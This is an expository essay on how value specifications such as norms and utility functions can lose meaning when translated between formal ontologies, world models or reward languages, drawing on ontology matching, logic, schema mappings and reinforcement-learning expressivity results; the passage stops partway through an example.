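# Can value specifications survive translation between formal ontologies?

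## What an ontology and a value specification are, and what a translation can lose

A value specification is a formal statement of what a person or program should do or prefer, such as a deletion rule in a hospital's database or the utility function of a planning program. It takes its terms from an ontology, a formal account of what kinds of things there are and how they relate. A rule about patient records, for example, needs an ontology with a class of patient records. These terms can change when two hospitals merge their databases or a program replaces its model of the world with a better one, and someone then has to restate the specification in the new terms. The restated version may have a different meaning and may lead to different decisions.

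### Ontologies

*Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (Guarino, 1998) describes an ontology, in the computer science sense, as a vocabulary plus a set of explicit assumptions about the intended meaning of its words, usually written as logical axioms. In the university example of *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023), Student and Faculty are classes, which stand for sets of things. The words teaches and hasClassmate are relations, which hold between pairs of things, and alex and mary are individuals. An axiom might add that nobody is both Student and Faculty. From that axiom and the fact that Mary belongs to Faculty, a reasoner (a program that draws logical conclusions) can infer that Mary is not a student.

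Axioms fix meaning only in part. Using the example of blocks on a table, Guarino takes the meaning of "above" to be a function that gives, for each possible arrangement of the blocks, the pairs of which "above" is true. The meaning cannot be a list of the blocks that are currently above others, because that list changes with every move. Axioms can exclude some wrong readings, such as one on which a block is above itself, but they usually allow others that the author did not intend. So two systems can share a vocabulary and still disagree about a piece of information. Two ontologies can even have compatible axioms when the meanings their authors intended do not overlap at all.

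Much of the remaining meaning comes from ordinary words. Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, compared two axioms in OWL, the standard ontology language of the web. One makes Biology and Chemistry disjoint, so that nothing is both, and the other does the same for Dog and GermanShepherd. The axioms have the same logical form, and a reasoner detects no error in either. Readers can tell that the axiom about dogs is false because they know what the names mean. Neuhaus therefore counts the names and the annotations (comments, plain-language definitions, even pictures) as parts of the ontology, and notes that the axioms typically capture only a fraction of what the annotations convey.

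### Norms and utility functions

A value specification can be a set of norms, which make actions obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Deontic logic studies these notions. Its usual notation is O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and P*p* for "it is permitted that *p*", as in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists other notions in the field, including the supererogatory (what goes beyond duty), claims, powers and immunities.

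Most norms in practice are conditional. "If a patient asks, erase the record" creates no obligation until a patient asks. Logicians call the step from a conditional norm and the facts to a concrete obligation "factual detachment". The resulting obligation, such as "erase Ms Berg's record", is a verdict. According to *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), deontic logics based on preferences treat conditional norms elegantly, but factual detachment is difficult in them.

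A utility function, the other form, gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for better, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc writes this as a function U: O → ℝ, where O is the set of states in the agent's ontology. "Ontology" here has the looser sense of the agent's world model, with whatever variables and states it contains, even if nobody has written axioms for it. The utility function still depends on the ontology, because without those states U has nothing to assign numbers to.

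A translation can preserve a rule perfectly even if the rule is bad. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems built on language models, points out that ontologies can make goals and norms explicit and checkable but cannot settle which values a system should adopt.

Translation matters for AI because designers write goals in their own terms, while a system that learns its own model of the world may divide the world up differently. De Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent changes its model and its old goal is no longer well defined. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts, and propose coining new words to bridge them. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*,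 showed that machines that infer what people want from what they do can make systematic errors about people's values if they ignore the concepts people use. Some of what people value may have no counterpart anywhere, such as the happiness of ghosts, an example from the online essay *The Pointers Problem*.

Two experiments on planetary orbits show that a model can predict well without relying on the concepts we expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted them accurately, but when they trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, the forces were badly wrong. The law of gravity they implied looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one slice of the data to another.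 In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) simplified the task, changed the training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With two positions, they could read the force off the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). With a hundred, the fit for force dropped to about 0.9, while the fit for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse was about 0.998, and the predictions were better. A goal about forces would therefore translate almost exactly into the two-position network's terms, but only roughly into the hundred-position network's. These are small networks on a toy problem, so the results are evidence that the mismatch can happen, but hardly any evidence of how often it does.

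### Correspondences and their scores

To translate a rule from one ontology to another, someone has to pair up their terms. *The category of networks of ontologies* (Euzenat, 2014) defines a correspondence as a triple ⟨e, e′, r⟩, where e is an entity from one ontology, e′ is an entity from the other, and r is the relation that is supposed to hold between them. In Euzenat's examples, the relation between two classes is equivalence (=), narrower than (≤), broader than (≥) or disjointness (⊥). An alignment is a set of correspondences between two ontologies. This sense of the word is unrelated to "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

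Programs can propose alignments, and researchers score them against a reference alignment, a set of correspondences that experts have judged right. If A is the program's alignment and R the reference, then *Evaluating Ontology Matching Systems on Large, Multilingual and Real-world Test Cases* (2012) gives the definitions as

- precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|, the share of proposed correspondences that are right;
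- recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|, the share of right correspondences that the program proposed;
- F-measure = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), their harmonic mean.

*Multilingual ontology matching based on Wiktionary data accessible via SPARQL endpoint* (2011) describes a program that translated the terms of a French ontology using Wiktionary and proposed 54 correspondences. The reference alignment had 97, including 53 of the program's 54. Precision was 53/54, or 0.98, and recall was 53/97, or 0.55, which gives an F-measure of 0.70. These scores weight every correspondence equally, but a rule depends more on some than on others. High precision does not help a rule that uses one of the 44 correspondences the program missed.

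Wrong correspondences often link related concepts. *The Science Data Lake* (2026), which presents a database linking research topics to 13 ontologies, reports a check of 300 machine-made pairings. Of the 100 pairs with similarity scores between 0.85 and 0.95, 51 were equivalent and 49 were related but not equivalent, like "Bioelectronics" and "Biosensors". Such a link is useful to someone searching the literature, but in a rule it changes what the rule applies to.

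### A hospital rule in two schemas

Suppose a hospital keeps its data under schema A, a small ontology with classes for patient records and staff rosters, and an axiom that nothing is both. Schema A contains this rule: a hospital must erase a patient record on request unless it is needed for treatment. Read the rule as complete, so that the hospital has no other duty to erase anything. In symbols:

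O erase(x) ↔ record(x) ∧ requested(x) ∧ ¬needed(x)

The hospital then moves to schema B. B has terms for requesting, erasing and staff rosters, but none for patient records or for treatment. The nearest it offers is a broad class "file", with an axiom that every staff roster is a file, and a property "belongs to an open case". An engineer maps record to file, and needed-for-treatment to open case. Neither choice is silly. Patient records are files, and most patients under treatment have an open case. The rule becomes:

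O erase(x) ↔ file(x) ∧ requested(x) ∧ ¬open(x)

| Someone asks the hospital to erase | Rule in A | Translated rule in B |
|---|---|---|
| a closed-case record of no further use in treatment | erase | erase |
| an open-case record in use for treatment | no duty to erase | no duty to erase |
| a closed-case record that a specialist still needs | no duty to erase | erase |
| a record of no use in treatment, with the case open over a billing dispute | erase | no duty to erase |
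| a staff roster that belongs to no open case | no duty to erase | erase |

The hospital must now destroy its own roster if anyone asks, and destroy a record that a specialist is relying on. The mistake is using the relation "=". A record is narrower than a file, so the right correspondence is ⟨record, file, ≤⟩. Being needed for treatment and belonging to an open case only overlap, and none of Euzenat's four relations expresses that. But correcting the alignment would not fix the rule, because schema B has no expression that separates patient records from other files. The engineer would have to change B by adding one.

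### Four tests of survival

"Did the rule survive?" can mean at least four things. The names for them below are working distinctions, not established terms of the field.

*Term coverage* means that every term in the specification has a counterpart in the target ontology. The hospital rule meets this condition because "record" corresponds to "file", "needed" corresponds to "open case", and the words for requesting and erasing carry over unchanged.

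*Entailment preservation* means that whatever followed from the specification before translation still follows after it, and that nothing new follows in the old vocabulary. The rule fails on both counts. In A it follows that the hospital never has a duty to erase a staff roster. In B that conclusion is gone, and it follows instead that the hospital must erase a roster on request if the roster belongs to no open case. (Engineers who merge ontologies run two related checks: coherence, that no class becomes impossible to fill, and conservativity, that no new relations arise among the old terms.)

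*Verdict preservation* means that the original and the translation give the same answer on every concrete case. For a norm, the answer is whether an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. For a utility function, it is which of two outcomes is better, since the numbers have no fixed scale. Three of the five rows in the table describe failures.

*Choice preservation* means that an agent following the translated specification picks the same actions as an agent following the original would in the situations it meets. A deletion program that runs on B's rule fails this test the first time a nurse asks it to erase a roster.

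Full term coverage does not guarantee any of the other three, as the hospital rule shows. The other three do not require full term coverage either, if a counterpart has to be a single term. If schema B had contained the property "concerns a patient", the engineer could have written "file that concerns a patient", which would have preserved the meaning of the record even though schema B had no single term for it.

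A translation that preserves entailments also preserves verdicts, provided that the facts of the case are translated in the same way as the rule. If certain facts and the rule together yield a verdict, then in classical logic the rule alone entails the conditional "if these facts, then this verdict". The translation preserves that conditional, and the ban on new consequences prevents extra verdicts. The condition can fail if, for example, neither schema has a term for staff rosters and B mentions them only in a comment attached to "file". The translated rule is then the old rule with the names changed, so every consequence has a counterpart and nothing new follows. But a clerk who reads the comment will still enter the roster as a file, and the hospital will have to erase it. Neuhaus's point about annotations applies here, because the problem lies in a part of the ontology that no reasoner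 checks.

A translation can also preserve every verdict about erasure and still lose a consequence of the original ontology. For example, if schema A had an additional axiom that every record has a custodian, a translation could drop that axiom without changing any of those verdicts.

A translation that preserves verdicts also preserves choices if the agent knows which case it is in and its verdicts leave it only one thing to do. Where the rules permit several actions, two agents can pick differently. Choices can also change when the agent is uncertain. For example, a translation might change the utilities of three outcomes from 0, 1 and 10 to 0, 9 and 10, which keeps their ranking. Suppose the agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on either scale, so the agent takes it under the original utilities, where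 the middle outcome is worth 1, but not under the translated ones, where it is worth 9.

Matching choices are weak evidence of matching verdicts. The deletion program can behave perfectly for years if nobody asks it to erase a roster or a record whose status differs between the schemas. Agents can also coordinate with hardly any shared terms. In *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies*, Zaccarini and Masolo (2025) imagine a believer in the Greek gods who, whenever it is about to rain, says that Zeus is in a bad mood. A listener who thinks the world is only a series of states of a matrix can learn to plan for rain on hearing this, without believing in Zeus or representing him in the matrix.

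## What logic proves about translation between formal theories

Logicians can prove exactly what a translation preserves once the specification is written as a theory, which is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. For a norm, the axioms are those of the ontology plus the rule itself. Most of the examples below concern a company's rules on gifts to staff and treat "must declare" as an ordinary predicate, leaving aside the special logic of obligation.

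### Interpretations, faithful and otherwise

Friedman and Visser (2025), in *When Bi-interpretability implies Synonymy*, define a translation τ from the language of a theory T₁ to the language of a theory T₂ by two choices: a formula δ(x) of T₂ that picks out the things T₁ is about, and a formula of T₂ for each predicate of T₁. These choices determine the rest of the translation. "And", "or" and "not" stay as they are, and "for every x" becomes "for every x such that δ(x)".

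Write T ⊢ φ for "φ follows from T". The translation is an interpretation of T₁ in T₂ if theorems go to theorems:

if T₁ ⊢ φ, then T₂ ⊢ τ(φ)

Suppose one company makes staff declare gifts worth more than £50, and a stricter company makes them declare every gift.

- T₁: ∀x (gift(x) ∧ over50(x) → declare(x))
- T₂: ∀x (gift(x) → declare(x))

If both companies use the same words and each word is mapped to itself, the mapping is an interpretation, because T₁'s axiom follows from T₂'s. But T₂ also entails that staff must declare a £5 box of chocolates, a case that T₁ left open, so an interpretation can add duties. In the extreme case, a T₂ that contradicted itself would entail everything, including the translation of any rule. The hospital's deletion rule fails even the weak condition of being an interpretation, because its translation lost a theorem about staff rosters.

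An interpretation is faithful, in the definition of *Recursive functions and existentially closed structures* (2017), if the converse holds as well:

T₁ ⊢ φ if and only if T₂ ⊢ τ(φ)

- T₁: ∀x (gift(x) ∧ over50(x) → declare(x))
- T₂: the same axiom, plus ∀x (taxi(x) → receipt(x))

The axiom about taxi receipts implies nothing about gifts, so T₂ is what logicians call a conservative extension of T₁. It adds words and axioms but proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Explicit definitions are always conservative. For example, the company could define "reportable" as "gift worth more than £50" without changing anyone's duties.

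Other additions need more care, because two axioms can each be conservative alone but not together. Suppose one department adds "every gift is a perk" and another adds "staff must declare every perk". Neither axiom alone implies anything new about gifts, but together they imply that staff must declare every gift, which an engineer who checks each addition separately will miss.

### Round trips

Two theories are mutually interpretable if each has an interpretation in the other. This sounds like equivalence but is much weaker.

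- T₁: the predicate acceptable(x), with no axioms
- T₂: ∀x acceptable(x)

Because T₁ proves only logical truths, mapping "acceptable" to itself gives an interpretation of T₁ in T₂. We can also interpret T₂ in T₁ by translating acceptable(x) as x = x, which is true of everything, so T₂'s axiom becomes a logical truth. In some models of T₁ (situations in which its axioms are true), some gifts are acceptable and others are not. If we use the translations to build a model of T₂ from one of these, and then a model of T₁ from that, every gift is acceptable in the final model. *Bi-interpretation in weak set theories* (2020) makes the general point that after such a round trip, the new model need not have the same structure as the original, or even make the same sentences true.

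Definitional equivalence rules this out. Let t be the construction that turns models of T₁ into models of T₂, and s the one that goes back. Chen and Meadows (2025), in *Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-interpretability Apart*, require that both round trips end exactly where they began:

s(t(A)) = A for every model A of T₁, and t(s(B)) = B for every model B of T₂

*A theory satisfying a strong version of Tennenbaum's theorem* (2023) gives the example of the integers with plus and the integers with minus. Each operation has a definition in terms of the other:

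- x − y = z means x = z + y
- x + y = z means z − y = x

Bi-interpretability is slightly weaker. The round trip has to end in a structural copy of the original, and the theory must be able to define which thing in the copy corresponds to which thing in the original. Chen and Meadows use a simple example to show that the two relations differ. The first theory has axioms that there are infinitely many things, and no other vocabulary. The second adds a name, c, but no axioms about it. Translating from the second theory to the first involves deleting the thing that c names, and translating back involves constructing a new thing for c to name. The result is a structural copy of the original, but exact return is impossible because the language without the name cannot pick out one thing among infinitely many that are all alike.

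Bi-interpretable theories still preserve entailments, because a copy makes the same sentences true as the original. That is enough for most mathematical purposes, but it may not be enough for a rule that protects a particular person, because after translation there and back her name refers to a counterpart in the copy. Natural examples of bi-interpretable theories that can recover only a copy are rare. Friedman and Visser proved that there are translations that recover the original if the theories can code sequences of their own objects and the interpretations translate single objects as single objects and identity as identity. Chen and Meadows confirmed one natural example where only a copy can be recovered, the pair consisting of a theory of countable sets and second-order arithmetic (the theory of numbers and sets of numbers).

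The relations secure the tests of survival as follows.

| | Term coverage | Entailment preservation | Verdict preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | yes, if phrases count as counterparts | keeps old consequences, may add new ones | keeps old verdicts, may decide open cases |
| Faithful interpretation | yes | yes | yes, if the facts go through the same translation |
| Mutual interpretability | yes, both ways | as for interpretation, both ways | as for interpretation, both ways |
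| Definitional equivalence | yes, both ways | yes, both ways | yes, both ways, on the same condition about facts |

None of them guarantees choice preservation by itself, even where the rule permits only one action, because the agent still has to work out which action that is. Friedman and Visser point out that even definitionally equivalent theories can differ in whether they have a computable model, one whose basic facts a program could calculate. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the everyday example of "eat out less" and "cook at home more", which mean nearly the same thing, although it is easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants one could avoid.

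### Truth under a change of notation

In the 1980s the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed institution theory to cover many logics at once. An institution has a collection of vocabularies and, for each vocabulary, its sentences, its models and a relation ⊨ of truth in a model. A map σ from an old vocabulary to a new one must then do two things. It turns each old sentence φ into a new sentence σ(φ). In the opposite direction, it turns each new model M′ into an old model M′|σ, by forgetting whatever the old vocabulary cannot describe. The satisfaction condition ties the two together:

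M′ ⊨ σ(φ) if and only if M′|σ ⊨ φ

In words, truth does not change under a change of notation.

Word-for-word copying can violate this. Suppose the old register lists only gifts, and its rule is that every entry must be signed, ∀x signed(x). The new register lists gifts and invoices. One week, staff sign for all the gifts and none of the invoices. The gifts alone satisfy the old rule, but the copied rule, still ∀x signed(x), also covers the invoices, so the week breaks it. The correct translation is ∀x (gift(x) → signed(x)), which restricts "every" to the things the old register listed, just as δ does in an interpretation.

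The condition therefore requires that each new situation be readable in the old terms, which takes more than a dictionary. If the new system keeps only monthly totals, nobody can recover which gifts were worth more than £50, so there is no M′|σ and no map. But the condition does not require every old situation to have a counterpart. If the new register cannot record a gift from a relative, a map can satisfy the condition without covering such gifts. So the condition guarantees verdict preservation only for cases the new vocabulary can describe.

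Ontology alignments are looser than these maps. In Euzenat's account, a correspondence is a constraint on pairs of models. For example, ⟨c, c′, ≤⟩ holds of a model m of one ontology and a model m′ of the other when m(c) ⊆ m′(c′), meaning everything in c is also in c′. Many models of the second ontology can satisfy this for a single model of the first, so an alignment usually does not determine a translation. Alignments also have no standard semantics, so two programs could derive different conclusions from the same alignment. Some proposals assume that both ontologies describe the same domain, others connect separate domains, and one allows an individual in one ontology to be a set in the other.

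### Merging two classes and trying to separate them again

Database researchers face the same looseness when they move data between schemas, and they have worked out when the move is reversible. Fagin and Nash (2007), in *The Structure of Inverses in Schema Mappings*, study mappings made of rules of the form

∀x ∀y (α(x, y) → ∃z β(x, z))

where α is a conjunction of facts in the source database and β a conjunction of facts in the target. A target database that obeys all the rules for a given source is a solution for that source. Each source has many solutions, since these rules can require facts but never forbid extra ones.

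Fagin proposed in 2006 that a mapping has an inverse if translating out and back links a source database I to a database J exactly when J contains all of I's facts. J may also contain other facts, which could be a problem for a rule that depends on the absence of a fact. But Fagin and Nash show that every invertible mapping has a "normal" inverse, which returns exactly I when a program applies the two mappings in turn.

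For an inverse to exist, no two different source databases may have the same set of solutions. Fagin called this the unique-solutions property. To see it fail, merge gifts and loans into one class of benefits:

- gift(x) → benefit(x)
- loan(x) → benefit(x)

Suppose one source database contains only gift(watch) and another contains only loan(watch). Both have the same solutions, namely all the target databases that contain benefit(watch), so no procedure can determine from the target which source it came from. A rule that staff must declare gifts but not loans has no correct translation here, because any formula about benefits gives the same result for the watch in both cases.

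Marking only the loans, with loan(x) → benefit(x) ∧ returnable(x), separates the two databases above but doesn't make the mapping invertible. A database with just loan(watch) has the same solutions as one with both loan(watch) and gift(watch), and the schema allows both facts at once. The engineer needs a mark for each class, say "given" and "lent".

A mapping must have unique solutions to have an inverse, and unique solutions are sufficient when each rule has a single fact as its premise, as here. In general, the mapping needs the stronger subset property, which requires I′ to contain every fact in I whenever every solution for I′ is also a solution for I. Fagin and Nash proved that deciding invertibility is coNP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on every mapping. However, when a mapping has no inverse, there is always a fairly small counterexample made of one fact and one database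 of limited size. In the gift case, these are gift(watch) and the database containing loan(watch).

Full inverses are rare in practice because most mappings lose some of the data. Researchers have therefore defined weaker inverses. *The language of plain SO-tgds* (Arenas, Pérez and colleagues, 2013) discusses one of these, the maximum recovery, which exists for every mapping of this kind and recovers as much of the data as the target allows. In the watch example, it recovers the statement that the watch was a gift or a loan.

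A rule can survive translation without a full inverse, as long as it gives the same verdict on any two source databases that have the same solutions. For example, if staff must declare both gifts and loans, the rule still works after the translation merges the two categories, even though the data has permanently lost the distinction. This condition is easier to satisfy than invertibility, and it is the better one to check when only one rule has to be translated.

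### Goals that the target language cannot state

Better marks or a better map cannot help if the target language cannot express the specification. The best-studied examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. In the standard set-up, the agent moves between states by taking actions, and a policy specifies which action it takes in each state. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and the next state). The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted.

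Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey to such an agent. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the four acceptable policies are to go only north, only south, only east or only west. This is easiest to see when the agent may start in any square. All four policies are then optimal only if every move is optimal in every square, which makes a zigzag optimal too.

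A smaller case, modelled on another of their examples, shows the arithmetic. An agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it presses the left or the right button. The task is to press different buttons in the two rooms. Since the reward ignores history, the value of a policy is the sum of a part earned in room 1 and a part earned in room 2. Write u for the first part and v for the second, with L and R for the buttons:

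(u_L + v_R) + (u_R + v_L) = (u_L + v_L) + (u_R + v_R)

The acceptable policies are on the left of the equation and the unacceptable ones on the right. The totals are equal, so the two acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than both of the unacceptable ones. The designer could solve this by adding the last button pressed to the agent's state, because the reward could then depend on how the two presses compare. This enlarges the target ontology, which is also the remedy for the hospital's missing class for patient records.

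Not every failure of this kind matters. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, no reward can favour a policy over a rival that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. The agent behaves identically either way, so choices survive. To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the policies in a set became less alike. But random sets of policies are not much like goals that people have, so this is weak evidence about how often a real goal would fail. (Abel and Ho later restated the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. That is too strong: with one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or neither, which covers every possible set.)

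Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a task and a finite environment and either returns a reward that expresses the task or reports that none exists. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore have no correct translation to give it.

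Later work describes more exactly what Markov rewards can express. Abel and Ho review a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues, which shows that a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice under risk, and the fifth concerns preferences over time. The theorem lets the discount vary from step to step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express three classes of task: tasks that balance several objectives, tasks that depend on attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

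Other goal languages have different gaps. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them. Language X is at least as expressive as language Y if, in every environment E, X can produce every ranking of policies that Y can:

Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for all E

They settled this for all 289 ordered pairs. The table gives five of the languages, with something each cannot express.

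| Goal language | How it scores a policy | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected discounted sum of rewards for single steps | "choose different actions in the two states" above the alternatives |
| Reward machine | the same, with a finite memory of the past | some rankings in which a tiny change of policy makes a sudden difference |
| Linear temporal logic | probability that a true-or-false formula holds of the whole trajectory | three fixed policies in strict order, in an environment without chance |
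| Limit average reward | average reward in the long run | any preference about the early steps alone |
| Function on trajectories | expected score of the whole trajectory | "reach the goal with probability at least 0.5, and more makes no difference" |

A goal in temporal logic may have no counterpart as a reward machine, and a reward machine may have no counterpart in temporal logic. The most expressive language in Subramani and colleagues' hierarchy is a ranking of all policies, which can state any goal by definition. They suspect that the languages at the top of the hierarchy are intractable to optimise in general.

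These negative results are about whole rankings of policies, so they are failures of verdict preservation. A translated goal could rank bad policies wrongly and still have the same best policy, and a perfect optimiser would then choose as before. Subramani and colleagues still prefer the stricter standard of preserving the whole ranking, because real agents often fail to find the best policy, and then the order of the rest matters. Some of their positive results are also of limited use, because one equivalence holds only if the designer may apply any function, however irregular, to the total reward, and others need a separate reward function for every possible step in the environment.

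Researchers have kept extending these languages. Ordinary reward machines can typically track only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory, so they cannot express a rule like "return as many tools as you borrowed", which requires counting without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) introduces a version that can count. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) adds rewards that vary randomly, which ordinary machines cannot represent.

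Sometimes the obstacle is in the preferences themselves. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) has an example with three responses, where the pooled judgements favour y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃, and y₃ over y₁, each with probability 2/3. A reward gives each response one number, so the differences around the circle must add up to zero:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0

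But the judgements require all three differences to be positive, so no reward agrees with all of them. This is true even though the responses have different features and the model has every term it needs to tell them apart.

### A wrong map can satisfy every theorem

All of these results take the map as given and establish what follows from it, but none establishes that it pairs the right concepts. Suppose two companies keep a record of transfers between people, with the axioms that every transfer has exactly one giver and exactly one recipient, and that nobody is both. In the old system, the recipient must declare the transfer. An engineer misreads the column headings and swaps the roles, so in the new system the giver must declare it. The axioms treat the roles alike, so they remain true after the swap, and swapping again restores every model exactly. The old and new theories are therefore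 definitionally equivalent, which is the strongest relation in this section.

The old records still give the right answers, because the conversion also swaps the names in them. But clerks fill in new records according to the headings, so the company now pursues the wrong person for a declaration.

Zaccarini and Masolo explain why logic alone cannot catch this. People can agree on the truth value of every sentence in a formal language and still connect those sentences with quite different states of affairs. They warn that if users assume they mean the same thing because they share an ontology, their mistakes can be harmful and hard to detect. In the example, a reasoner would find no inconsistency, so someone has to compare the columns with what the clerks put in them.

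## Moving goals and concepts between agents' world models

Logic can show what a given map preserves, but an agent that replaces its model of the world may have no map to start from. De Blanc's example of such an ontological crisis is a program whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The program models the world with classical physics and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that does not represent atoms as separate objects, it cannot evaluate any state until it has translated its goal.

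### A map built from the structure of two models

De Blanc's method covers finite-state models, in which the agent never observes the state directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, column j of a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from state j to each state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models must have the same actions and sensor readings, because these depend on the agent's body, not its beliefs.

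Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states back to old ones, because the agent can then value a new state by what it corresponds to in the old model:

U₁ = U₀ ∘ φ

The map is stochastic, so it can match one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The new state's value is the average of those old states' values, weighted by the probabilities.

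De Blanc sets three conditions on φ. It should depend only on the models' structure, not on how their states are labelled. It should match the models exactly if their structures are identical, and almost exactly if their structures are nearly identical. De Blanc expects near matches to be common because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

De Blanc measures the match by adding a map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, either model can simulate the other, a relation computer scientists call bisimulation. One can predict what action x does in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying x there, and translating the result back. In matrices this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. The sensor readings should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

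The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero if q equals p, and large if q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms. Those products have mismatched dimensions, so the version above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

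In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U₀ = (0, 0, 0, 1). The old model's matrices for moving right and for the sensor are:

```
T₀ᴿ =  0 0 0 0        A₀ =  1 0 0 0
       1 0 0 0              0 1 1 0
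       0 1 0 0              0 0 0 1
       0 0 1 1
```

Column 2 of T₀ᴿ shows that moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, and column 4 shows that an agent at the right-hand wall stays where it is. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells, with matrices that follow the same pattern. De Blanc searched for the maps with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave:

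```
φ =  1  0  0      0  0        φ⁻¹ =  1  0.014  0.001  0
     0  1  0.503  0  0               0  0.715  0      0
     0  0  0.496  1  0               0  0.270  0.283  0
     0  0  0      0  1               0  0      0.715  0
                                     0  0      0      1
```

The map φ matches the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and splits the new middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The new utilities are U₀φ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would want.

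The map fits the sensor readings almost perfectly, but the movements less well. In the new model, a step right from the middle cell leads to cell 4. The old model represents that middle cell as (0, 0.503, 0.496, 0). Moving right turns this into (0, 0, 0.503, 0.496), which φ⁻¹ translates back as roughly (0.001, 0, 0.142, 0.360, 0.496). The old model therefore gives the correct cell a probability of only 36%, and the wall almost 50%. No map could fit perfectly, because crossing the corridor takes three moves in one model and four in the other.

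De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, so a state translated there and back is nearly recovered. That is true of the ends. Old cells 2 and 3 return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but the new middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.276, and it is more likely to come back as cell 2 (0.360) or cell 4 (0.355). (The paper also gives 0.137 for one entry of φφ⁻¹ where the multiplication gives 0.001. With 0.137, the probabilities in that column would add up to 1.136.)

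The goal survives because it concerns a cell that the sensor can identify. If the valuable cell had instead been old cell 3, the translated utilities would be (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). Old cell 3 was two steps from the left wall and one step from the right wall, and nobody had any reason to say which distance mattered. The agent would prefer the new cell one step from the right wall, which is the wrong cell if the programmer cared about the distance from the left wall.

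The problem is milder for goals that come in degrees. If each step to the right was worth one more unit, the old utilities were (0, 1, 2, 3) and the new ones are about (0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3). The order is preserved, but the two middle steps are now worth half as much as the others, which can change the agent's choices when outcomes are uncertain.

### Two states that differ only in value

Suppose a button in a corridor toggles a lamp in a closed room. An agent in the corridor can press the button or wait, and it sees the same thing whether the lamp is on or off. Its goal is for the lamp to be on. Now suppose the agent gets a new model with two states, p and q, and the same structure. Pressing the button switches between the states, waiting leaves the state unchanged, and the agent sees the same thing in both.

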